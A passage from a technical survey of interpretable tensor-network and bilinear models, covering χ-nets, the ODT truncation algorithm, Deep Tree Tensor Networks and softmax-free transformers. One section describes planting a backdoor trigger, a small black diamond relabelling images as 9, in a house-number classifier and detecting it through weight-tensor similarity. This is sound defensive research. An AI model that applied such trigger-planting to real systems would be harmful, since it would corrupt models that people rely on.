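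Shuffling the pixels shows this. If the columns of the first matrix are shuffled in the same way, the network's output stays the same and no other weight has to change. In a spatial tree, the same shuffle can greatly increase the bond dimension. The rank across a cut bond also has a different meaning, because the two sides of the cut hold different copies of the same image instead of different regions. Removing directions from a bond simplifies the model, but it isn't coarse-graining in the sense of a spatial tree or MERA, because the removed details needn't be smaller in scale than the ones that remain.

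Composing layers can also compensate for a bad input order. Eigel, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains*, stacked layers that are each a tensor train. One of their test functions is (x₁ − x₃)²(x₂ − x₄)². A single tensor train with the variables in numerical order needs a bond dimension of 9 and 180 parameters. Two layers can represent the function exactly with bond dimensions of at most 2, because one layer can compute the differences and the next can multiply their squares. Training found the exact solution with four variables but only a good approximation with five. The experiments include no images or interpretability tests, so they illustrate the advantage of depth but don't show that it helps on real data.

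### Finding the directions that later layers use

To simplify a trained χ-net, Dooms and colleagues developed an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

1. **Orthogonalise, from the bottom up.** Use Murota and Kobori's conversion for trees to turn everything below the final matrix into isometries. Each remainder goes into both inputs of the next layer, and one split per layer is enough, because all tensors at that height are equal.
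2. **Diagonalise, from the top down.** For each bond, contract the network with a copy of itself, leaving only that bond open. The result is a small square matrix, the Gram matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions of the bond, and each eigenvalue is the share of the weight tensor's squared length that passes through that direction. The isometries below the bond cancel, so the computation needs only the layers above it.
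3. **Truncate.** Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and remove the rest from the layers on both sides of the bond.

The usual alternative is to run a singular value decomposition (SVD) on each layer separately, which ignores how later layers use that layer's outputs. If a layer computes 256 equally strong features and the next one uses only three of them, the SVD finds 256 important directions, while ODT finds at most three.

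ODT also differs from Stoudenmire's algorithm in that it uses only the weights, whereas Stoudenmire's keeps the directions that are common in the training images. ODT can therefore preserve a rare pattern that the classifier relies on, but it can also preserve directions that matter only for images that never occur. Dooms and colleagues describe incorporating the data as ongoing work.

The method comes with an error bound. An unfolded tree with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds. If the eigenvalues discarded at each bond add up to at most a fraction ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the total, then

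‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε ‖W‖,

where W and W′ are the weight tensors before and after truncation. With three layers and ε = 0.1, each bond may lose 0.07 per cent. (The condition printed in the paper adds up the squares of the eigenvalues, which is too lenient. With one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, dropping the hundred counts as a loss of 1 per cent, but removes half of the squared length.)

This bound applies to the weights, and the paper leaves a bound on the classification loss to future work. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the output changes by at most ε ‖W‖ ‖x‖^(2^L), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. An image of 1,024 mid-grey pixels has a vector of length 16, so for L = 3 the last factor is 16^8, or over 4 billion, and the limit is too loose to be useful in practice. Tests on data are needed to show whether a truncated χ-net still works.

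### Results on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues compared χ-nets with ReLU networks of the same depth on a greyscale version of SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 points |

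The χ-net is less accurate at every depth and needs four layers to match a two-layer ReLU network, although the abstract claims equal accuracy. Longer training may widen the gap, since it helped the ReLU networks but not always the χ-nets. Still, a purely linear model reached only 23 per cent accuracy, so multiplication provides nearly all the benefit of the ReLU function on this task.

ODT removed about 70 per cent of the three-layer network's internal dimensions without lowering its accuracy, and about 90 per cent with a small drop. The next table gives each bond's effective number of dimensions, which counts strong directions fully and weak ones hardly at all.

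| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the first matrix | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. At the last bond, the network only has to compute ten class scores, so at most ten directions can matter, whatever it has learned. If each of the four bonds starts with 256 dimensions, this limit alone allows 24 per cent of the total dimensions to be removed. At the first two bonds, the constant accounts for much of the weight. When Dooms and colleagues left it out, the effective dimension was about 14.

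In the first two layers, products with the constant make up about 90 per cent of the squared weights, or of a similar measure of size, and these products only add up features. The network is therefore close to a linear map followed by a single bilinear layer. This fits the accuracy table, where one layer reaches 83.8 per cent and two more add just 1.6 points.

### Digits from eigenvectors

Because the lower layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace features from the top layer back to the pixels. They took the interaction matrix for each digit and computed its eigenvectors, which turn a sum over pairs into a sum of squares. For example,

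x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The first square raises the output and the second lowers it. In the trained network, the strongest positive eigenvector for a digit looked like a typical example of that digit, and the next often showed its most distinctive stroke. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but some showed a stroke that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 so that it looks like a 9.

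These pictures are much clearer than the blends that Wall and D'Aguanno obtained from their tree, though they leave out the products formed in the lower layers. Single decisions were harder to explain. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9. The network still chose 3 by a small margin because many weak features counted against 9, so a person shown only the strongest features would have expected 9.

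Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret. In a later paper, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues distinguish the length of a model's description from the difficulty of relating its parts to human concepts. Compression helps only if it shortens the description by more than it increases that difficulty. They also warn that layers may not match meaningful units of computation, since it is often possible to flatten several layers into one or spread a single layer over several. ODT shortens the description but keeps the layers. The remaining parts of the SVHN model happened to be recognisable, but the paper that reports this doesn't measure how well people understand them.

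### Comparing networks by their weights

If two networks unfold into trees of the same shape, one can compare their weight tensors directly. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute the cosine of the angle between these tensors. They use a version of the Gram calculation that moves up through both networks one layer at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of layers rather than the number of leaves. For a single bilinear layer with symmetric tables, a cosine of 1 means the two functions are equal up to a positive factor.

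They tested this by planting a backdoor in a one-layer SVHN network. In the second phase of training, a tenth of the images had a small black diamond in a corner and were labelled 9. The trigger then worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. To check whether a similarity measure could detect the change, they grouped networks from before and after the attack, took the average similarity within each group, and subtracted the average similarity between the two groups.

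| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Weight tensor | 0.24 |
| Weight tensor, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

The weight tensor showed the change without any triggered images and indicated which digit was affected. However, the test requires copies of the network saved before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished model won't have.

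Deeper networks are harder to compare because different trees can compute the same polynomial. Two layers can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) or as (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). The two weight tensors have no nonzero entries in common, even after each layer's tables are made symmetric, so the layer-by-layer similarity is 0. Averaging over all orders of the four leaves would remove the difference, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't do this because it would destroy the tree structure and require the full tensor. The same ambiguity affects ODT. A network that subtracts one of these products from the other always outputs zero, but its weight tensor has a positive length, and ODT would treat the directions involved as important.

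### Deep Tree Tensor Networks

The largest network in this family is the Deep Tree Tensor Network (DTTN) of Nie. It first divides an image into small patches and maps each to a vector of channels. The image then passes through a series of blocks, each of which computes

x + P( f₁(x) ∗ f₂(x) ),

where ∗ multiplies entry by entry and P is a linear map. Both branches, f₁ and f₂, contain a 3 × 3 filter for each channel and a matrix that mixes the channels, but in opposite orders, which saves parameters. The added x is a shortcut that makes training easier, and a constant in the input can absorb it into the block's tensor. Each block is therefore a bilinear layer, and L blocks unfold into a tree with 2^L leaves.

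Each leaf in DTTN receives the whole image, as in a χ-net, but DTTN also has some spatial structure. Like an ordinary convolutional network, it uses filters that combine only neighbouring positions, and it halves the grid's height and width between its four stages. The filters overlap, so the unfolded tree still doesn't divide the image into separate branches.

Nie presents the theorem mentioned earlier, about adding powers of x to the feature map, as an equivalence between DTTN and ordinary tensor networks. The theorem has little relevance to practical models, because the feature vector must contain every power of x up to 2^L, where L is the number of blocks. The medium-sized DTTN has 44 blocks, so each feature vector would need about 18 trillion entries.

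A high maximum degree doesn't make a network accurate, either. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a DTTN with 8 blocks and 256 channels reached 79.2 per cent accuracy, while one with 32 blocks but 64 channels reached 63.4 per cent.

The main test was the full ImageNet benchmark, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Model | Unfolds into a tree | Parameters | Accuracy |
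|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Net (earlier polynomial network), 90 rounds of training | yes | 12.3 million | 65.2% |
| DTTN-S, 90 rounds | yes | 12.3 million | 71.8% |
| DTTN-S, 300 rounds | yes | 12.3 million | 77.2% |
| DTTN-S with layer normalization, 300 rounds | no | 12.3 million | 79.4% |
| DTTN-L with layer normalization, 300 rounds | no | 35.9 million | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | no | 25.0 million | 77.2% |
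| DeiT-S (transformer) | no | 24.0 million | 81.2% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | no | 29.0 million | 81.3% |

The version that unfolds matches ResNet-50 with half the parameters and about the same computation. The comparison is loose, because Nie doesn't give the training length for ResNet-50 and trained DTTN with several kinds of augmentation. Even so, the result is a large advance over the chains and trees of the previous section, none of which had worked on photographs of this size. DTTN-L beats both transformers, but it needs nearly three times as much computation as Swin-T and doesn't unfold.

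The advantage disappears on small greyscale images, where DTTN-S scored 99.30 per cent on MNIST and 92.36 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Nie calls these the best results among tensor networks, but Žunkovič's ten averaged chains had already scored slightly higher on both.

### Why layer normalization breaks the unfolding

High-degree polynomials are sensitive to the size of their input. Doubling every input value multiplies a term of degree 8 by 256, so deep polynomial networks need a way to keep their values in range. Batch normalization rescales values using averages taken over many training examples. After training, these averages are fixed, so one can multiply them into the neighbouring weights. The χ-net uses a variant of this method, and DTTN-S uses it too, so both still unfold into a tree.

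Layer normalization instead subtracts the mean of each input vector's own entries and divides by their standard deviation, so both values change with the input. With two entries, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and so does (300, 1), while (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). The output jumps when the two entries change order, which no polynomial can do. DTTN also adds the normalized product to the shortcut, so the balance between the two depends on the image. Fixing the mean and standard deviation at their values for one image makes it possible to unfold the network, but the resulting tensor is correct only for that image.

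Without layer normalization, DTTN-S was 5.6 points less accurate after 90 rounds of training and 2.2 points less accurate after 300, so some of the benefit of normalization is faster learning. Nie's strongest models all use it, and none of them has a fixed weight tensor to analyse.

Nie did not test the interpretability of either version. The paper asserts that DTTN remains highly interpretable and refers to earlier work on tensor networks, including Ran and Su's, but its experiments measure accuracy, speed and prediction error. Applying ODT would not be straightforward. The first stage of DTTN-S has 56 × 56 positions with 96 channels each, or about 300,000 values, and the memory ODT needs grows with the cube of this number, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁶. The error bound would also be of little use, since a tree with 44 layers has about 35 trillion bonds and almost nothing could be truncated at each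 one. An analysis would have to use the shared local filters, and no one has yet published such a method for DTTN.

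## Can a transformer be rebuilt as a tensor network?

A transformer language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector and passes the vectors through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its result to its input, and this running total is called the residual stream.

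Matrix multiplication and addition already fit into a tensor network. The operations that don't are the nonlinear function in each feed-forward layer, the softmax in attention, and the normalization that keeps the vectors in range. In models of up to about 500 million parameters, multiplication can replace the nonlinear function and the softmax with little loss of performance. The normalization problem is only partly solved. The people who build these models also struggle to explain how they work.

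### Feed-forward layers as sums of pairs

About two thirds of a transformer's parameters are in the feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues (2021) left these layers out of their mathematical analysis of small transformers because the layers' nonlinear functions made the formulas intractable. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) extended the analysis to transformers with bilinear feed-forward layers.

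Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of features, such as "this word is a noun" or "the tone is negative", each with its own direction and strength. Each output of a bilinear layer is then a sum of terms that involve at most two features. With 30 active features there are 465 such terms, and a person can study them one at a time. Ordinary layers can't be broken down this way. For example, if a, b and c are each 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, a single ReLU neuron can compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 only if all three features are present. No sum of functions that each depend on at most two of these features can equal that output.

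Sharkey wrote out every route from the input tokens to the output for a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer receives the sum of the token's own vector and a contribution from each attention head, one of several attention operations run in parallel. With eight heads, this sum has nine terms, and the layer multiplies two copies of it, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 products. Sharkey kept softmax, so the attention weights in the formula are still a non-polynomial function of the text.

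Sharkey's larger hope was that people could understand a layer without listing all its features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, perhaps exponentially more, which would be too many to list. If a layer builds its features from a smaller set of parts, people could study those parts and the rules for combining them, much as they can understand a program by reading its code without running it on every input. Sharkey called this speculative and ran no experiments.

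### Reading a layer through its eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the eigenvector method that Dooms and colleagues later used on house numbers, and tried it on images and small language models. To explain an output, they pick a direction u in the layer's output space, for example the direction that raises the score of the digit 5, and add up the layer's interaction matrices with the entries of u as weights. If the symmetric version of this sum has eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the output along u is exactly

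λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes separately, so one can rank them by contribution and look at the largest. Because of the squares, an input that matches an eigenvector counts the same as one that matches the eigenvector's negative.

The image experiments used a network with one bilinear layer. The leading eigenvectors for MNIST digits look like characteristic strokes or whole digits. For Fashion-MNIST they pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a few eigenvalues for each digit are large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Networks of the same size that started from different random weights had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

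The pictures are clear partly because Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images. Without the noise, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels, which is a sign of overfitting. To confirm it, they used the eigenvectors to design a pattern that changes only pixels at the outer edge of the image, where digits almost never appear. Adding this pattern to test images made the network misclassify many of them. They designed the pattern without running the network, so they could predict from its weights behaviour that ordinary test images would not have revealed.

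They also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge to work out a hidden labelling rule. The rule labels an MNIST image "true" if it resembles a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. In a bilinear network trained on these labels, a single eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue, and it showed the target digit. However, a squared dot product matches this rule almost perfectly, since it is large for both an image and its negative. The method also doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which other researchers had solved with a combination of techniques.

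### Negation in a small language model

In a language model, it is less obvious which output directions to explain. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders trained on the inputs and outputs of feed-forward layers. Their main example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. The large entries in the interaction matrix link negation features with features that predict negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so the output feature responds to the combination.

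The eigenvalues show the same thing. Two stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two features gives this pattern because it equals one square minus another. The squares cancel when only one feature is active, and the positive square is larger when both are.

This account is incomplete. When the output feature is active, the two eigenvectors together predict its strength with a correlation of 0.66, so they account for 44 per cent of the variation. For large activations the correlation is 0.76. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand.

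A broader test used two larger models, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text from the FineWeb dataset. For most output features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In the larger model, with the language model's weights unchanged, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The decomposition needs no data, but the directions analyzed with it come from the autoencoder, which is trained on data.

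In these experiments, transformers with bilinear layers did almost as well as those with SwiGLU, the feed-forward layer that most current models use. With equal training data from the children's stories, the SwiGLU model reached a loss of 1.321 (lower is better) and the bilinear model reached 1.337. The SwiGLU model needed 6 per cent fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were 1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for bilinear.

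All the models in the study kept softmax attention, so each analysis covers a single feed-forward layer. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may not represent a single concept, because eigenvectors of the same matrix must be at right angles to each other even if the features the network uses are not.

### Attention without softmax

In ordinary attention, every position i has a query vector qᵢ, and every position j up to and including i has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The model computes all of them from the residual stream with learned matrices. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is a score for how much position i should attend to position j. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values.

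Bilinear attention has a second set of queries and keys, multiplies the two scores, and leaves out softmax:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)(q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ) vⱼ

Both queries are linear in the vector at position i, and both keys and the value are linear in the vector at position j. Each term of the output therefore multiplies two entries of the first vector by three entries of the second, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5. Following it with a bilinear feed-forward layer doubles the degree to 10. Stacking twelve such pairs gives a polynomial of degree 10¹².

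The weights in bilinear attention can be negative and need not add up to 1. Each weight is the product of two scores, so a position with scores of −1 and −3 gets a weight of 3, which is more than the weight of 2 for a position with scores of 2 and 1. One score table alone doesn't show whether a head attends to a position or subtracts it.

### Four models of 500 million parameters

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested whether language models can do without softmax. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, with SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers and softmax or bilinear attention. He measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0, which is about as uncertain as choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4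 per cent more training batches than the standard one.

Riggs doesn't take the 4 per cent at face value. His own estimate is that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than softmax attention. There are several reasons for such a wide range:

- **Speed.** Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because an optimised routine for graphics processors exists for it. Riggs counted both kinds as equally fast per step, on the assumption that similar engineering could close the gap.
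- **Parameters.** The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10 per cent more parameters. As a fairer comparison he tried differential attention, a published variant that also computes two attention patterns, but it did so badly that he suspected a bug or poor settings.
- **Size.** In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions were much worse. One could read this as a sign that they improve with scale. Riggs instead blames the code he started from, which other people had tuned for softmax models of exactly that size.

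With one model per combination, a 4 per cent difference could also be partly chance. The experiment shows that a transformer of this size can learn language about as well without softmax, but it gives no trend for predicting how much worse a model a hundred times larger would perform without it.

The models weren't entirely tensor networks either. They used RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Square roots and division are not polynomial operations, but Riggs says one can treat RMSNorm as a tensor network and that an explanation will follow. He also normalized the queries and keys, and accepts that this step doesn't fit a tensor network.

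Riggs lists scale invariance among the advantages of tensor transformers. Doubling the input of a single bilinear layer without constants multiplies all its outputs by four, so their proportions stay the same. This does not hold for a whole transformer, because the residual stream adds a layer's input x to its output B(x). Doubling x turns x + B(x) into 2x + 4B(x), which has different proportions.

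### When bilinear attention needs less computation

Softmax requires comparing every position with every earlier one, so the computation is proportional to n²d, where n is the sequence length and d is the number of entries in each query, key and value.

Bilinear attention can avoid the comparisons. The product of two dot products is itself a dot product of longer vectors:

(qᵢ · kⱼ)(q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ) = (qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ) · (kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ),

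where ⊗ lists all d² products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. The query part doesn't depend on j, so it can move outside the sum:

outputᵢ = (qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ) · Σⱼ (kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ) vⱼᵀ

The sum is a table with d² rows and d columns. The model can keep it as a running total, adding d³ products at each new position and then multiplying the table by the query part. The computation is proportional to nd³, which is less than n²d when n > d².

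For d = 128, a common size for an attention head, d² is 16,384. Riggs gives the threshold as 1,600 tokens, apparently by mistake, since his formula in the preceding line gives 1.6 × 10⁴. Constant factors raise the threshold to roughly 33,000 tokens, because softmax attention takes about n²d multiplications if it skips all later positions, while the running table takes about 2nd³. For a text of a million tokens, bilinear attention would still take about 30 times fewer multiplications.

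The saving comes with a loss, because the running table has a fixed size of about 2.1 million numbers per head. Softmax attention stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory reaches that size at 8,192 tokens and keeps growing with the text. Riggs describes the loss in terms of rank. Before the model masks out later positions, a matrix of bilinear attention weights has rank at most d², while softmax can reach full rank n. This limit starts to matter at around the text length where the running table begins to save computation.

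### Similarity between whole models

Once attention and feed-forward layers are polynomials, researchers can compare two models through their weights alone. They can use tensor similarity, the cosine between symmetrised weight tensors with which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues detected the backdoor. To compute it, let G be a table whose entry (i, j) measures how much hidden value i of one network overlaps with hidden value j of the other, as functions of the input. At the input, G is the identity. For a bilinear layer with matrices A and B and an output matrix D, and with primes for the second network, the next table is

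D [ (A G A′ᵀ) ∗ (B G B′ᵀ) + (A G B′ᵀ) ∗ (B G A′ᵀ) ] D′ᵀ,

where ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Each hidden value in the new layer comes from products of two old ones, so the overlap of two products is the product of the overlaps. The two terms cover the two ways of pairing the factors, which accounts for the fact that swapping A and B leaves the layer unchanged. The sum of the diagonal entries of the last table is the inner product of the two models.

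The paper also connects this inner product to behaviour. If the inputs are random vectors with independent, normally distributed entries, the average product of the two models' outputs is an exact function of their weights. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices P and Q, it is

2 Σ PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ + (Σ Pᵢᵢ)(Σ Qᵢᵢ).

If f = x₁² and g = x₂², their matrices have no nonzero entry in common, so the plain cosine is 0. But neither function is ever negative, so their outputs agree to some extent. The average product is 1 and the average square of each function is 3, which gives a similarity of 1/3. The paper calls this version of the similarity the Gaussian metric. The paper's layer-by-layer algorithm includes only the first of the two terms above, so it would give 0 for this pair.

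Real inputs are not Gaussian. To check how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine kinds of random input. They then compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine, but fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights had no effect on the answer but still counted in tensor similarity. Text may be closer to this exception, because a language model receives only the vectors of its own vocabulary, a tiny part of the input space that the Gaussian average covers. The definition allows other metrics, but the layer-by-layer calculation works only if the metric preserves the tree structure.

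### What the measure detected

In the backdoor test on house numbers, tensor similarity revealed the change without any triggered images, especially in the part of the tensor for digit 9. The part for digit 4 also changed, perhaps because a 4 looks like a 9. An investigator who didn't know the target would have to check all ten digits.

In a second experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, and then removed the 9s from the training data. After the removal, the part of the weight tensor for digit 9 again resembled its state before the network had seen any 9s. This reversal was much less clear in the raw weights and the outputs.

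They also followed a single bilinear layer as it learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks first memorise the training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Tensor similarity showed that the weights kept reorganising after accuracy on new examples reached 100 per cent, until the network settled on a few frequencies for its solution. The loss also kept falling until about then, so an ordinary training curve gives some hint of the change.

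All of these networks had one layer. To test language, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers on The Pile, a large collection of text. It has 2.9 million parameters, of which 2.1 million only translate between tokens and vectors. Instead of the usual normalization, they divided the whole sequence by one number computed from its first token, just before the output. This changes how confident the predictions are but not their ranking.

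They compared 101 versions of the model saved during training. Tensor similarity divided the training into several periods with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also kept changing through most of training. But the paper doesn't identify what the model learned at each transition. With two layers, different weight tensors can compute the same function, as with the two ways of grouping x₁x₂x₃x₄, so a drop in similarity doesn't prove that the function changed.

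Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that tensor similarity scales to language models. The calculation does extend to transformers, but the one in their paper is about 170 times smaller than those Riggs trained. The main limits they name are that the method works only for multilinear models, which excludes most of the best current models, and that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible. Even if multilinear models turn out to perform worse, the researchers would still use them as test beds for interpretability.

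### Why the models remain hard to understand

Riggs has since written that reverse-engineering tensor transformers is "STILL REALLY HARD". He was working on a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and said he couldn't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. He considers these models easier to interpret than ordinary transformers, so researchers who can't solve a problem in a tensor transformer are unlikely to solve it in an ordinary one.

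One difficulty is the number of terms. In the two-layer model trained on The Pile, each head in the second layer multiplies five vectors from the residual stream. Each vector is a sum of nine parts, one from the token itself and one from each of the eight heads in the first layer. Multiplying these out gives 9⁵ = 59,049 terms for a single head. Many may be negligible, but researchers would still have to identify which. When a reader pointed out that the safety organisation Redwood Research had tried to split ordinary networks into polynomial terms in 2022, Riggs replied that the same approach would fail on tensor transformers too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

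Compressing the model doesn't remove this difficulty. ODT reduces the number of directions between layers, but according to Riggs the remaining directions are densely connected, so it is hard to explain later features in terms of earlier ones. He has struggled to find a decomposition whose parts have a clear meaning. In early 2026 he estimated that four or five people were working on the problem full-time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* ranks interpretability as the least developed use of tensors in language models apart from tokenization.

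Riggs doubts that companies would use tensor transformers for their most capable models if they were, say, 50 per cent less efficient. He sees more promise in small models for a single high-stakes task, such as driving a car. A buyer might accept a less efficient model there if it were more reliable, but researchers would first have to learn to interpret such models well enough to improve them.

To make the problem easier, Riggs has begun to train tensor transformers on an artificial language whose rules he writes himself. In one version, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70 per cent of the time, "helps" 20 per cent and "finds" 10 per cent. Other rules depend on words that are further apart. For example, if "beach" appears and "big" comes some words later, the next word is "at". Because researchers know the rules, they can check an explanation of the model against them. They can also add more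 complicated patterns, such as nested brackets, one by one.

In a first two-layer model without feed-forward layers, the frequencies of word pairs were visible in the matrix that maps input tokens directly to output tokens. The language had four rules that span a gap. Two appeared clearly as positive entries in the table of attention scores between words. The other two appeared as negative entries, which a second negative factor later in the same head turned into a positive effect, so someone looking only for large positive scores would have missed them.

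## What carries over to ordinary transformers?

The language models in common use are not tensor networks, so the exact methods of the last two sections don't apply to them directly. Researchers have tried converting a trained model, describing it one input at a time, fitting a simpler model to its activations, and compressing its weights. None of these approaches gives an exact account of the original model that holds for every input.

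### Where the algebra stops

Attention starts with a step that is already multilinear. In matrix form, the attention score of token j for token i is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ,

where M is the product of the head's query and key matrices. (The formula leaves out word order.) Researchers can study M from the weights alone, as O'Desky (2026) did in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*. For typical weights, O'Desky proved, the symmetric part of M has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so finding this pattern in a trained head tells us nothing about what the head has learned. O'Desky considers the link between such properties and language processing poorly understood.

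The first two obstacles are softmax and normalization, neither of which is a polynomial. Very shallow models can do without normalization. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, removed it from a one-layer language model and saw no effect on the validation loss.

### How close SwiGLU is to a bilinear layer

The third obstacle is the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. LLaMA, Mistral and many other models use SwiGLU, which looks almost the same as a bilinear layer:

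bilinear: D(Lx ∗ Rx)

SwiGLU: D(swish(Lx) ∗ Rx), where swish(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)).

Here D, L and R are matrices and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. For one hidden unit, let a be its entry in Lx and b its entry in Rx. The unit's value is ab in the bilinear layer and g(a)ab in SwiGLU, where the gate g(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) lies between 0 and 1.

When a is close to zero, the gate is close to ½, and SwiGLU is nearly a bilinear layer at half strength. For larger values the gate acts as a switch: it is 0.98 at a = 4 and 0.02 at a = −4. Expanding it for small a gives

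g(a)ab = ½ab + ¼a²b − …

The second term multiplies three linear functions of the input, so an interaction matrix, which covers only pairs, has no place for it.

The two units also differ when the input changes sign. If a = 2 and b = 3, the bilinear unit gives 6 and the SwiGLU unit gives 5.3. If a = −2 and b = −3, the bilinear unit still gives 6, but the SwiGLU unit gives 0.7. The eigenvector method writes an output as a sum of squares, which can't represent this change in the SwiGLU unit's output.

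Unlike ReLU layers, both layers can quadruple their output when a large input doubles, so there is no fixed limit on how steeply the output can change. A method that depends on such a limit fails for both.

### One vector per token at every layer

Depth also means something different in a transformer than in a tree. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's state after every layer as a table with one row per token. A text of 1,024 tokens still has 1,024 vectors after the last layer, whereas a binary tree would have merged them into one after ten layers.

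The layers can still coarse-grain in another sense, because an attention head can summarize many tokens in a single vector. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case. A small model trained on Python code has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and stores the result as a single number, the model's estimate of nesting depth. A later head checks whether this number is above a threshold.

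Like averaging pixels, this keeps an overall quantity and discards the arrangement. The same number of brackets also gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

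This is one feature for one task, and it doesn't show that successive layers work at successively larger scales. Greenspan and colleagues' broader suggestion, that language models track slowly changing features such as the topic, doesn't link scale to depth either.

### Fine-tuning a model until it is bilinear

SwiGLU can be changed gradually into a bilinear layer by multiplying the gate's input by a number β, so that g(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βa)). With β = 1 this is the usual gate. With β = 0 the gate is always ½, and the next matrix can absorb that factor. Pearce and colleagues used this to convert TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. They set β to 0 immediately in one run and lowered it steadily from 1 to 0 in another, and both runs ended at the same loss.

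| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned with SwiGLU | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

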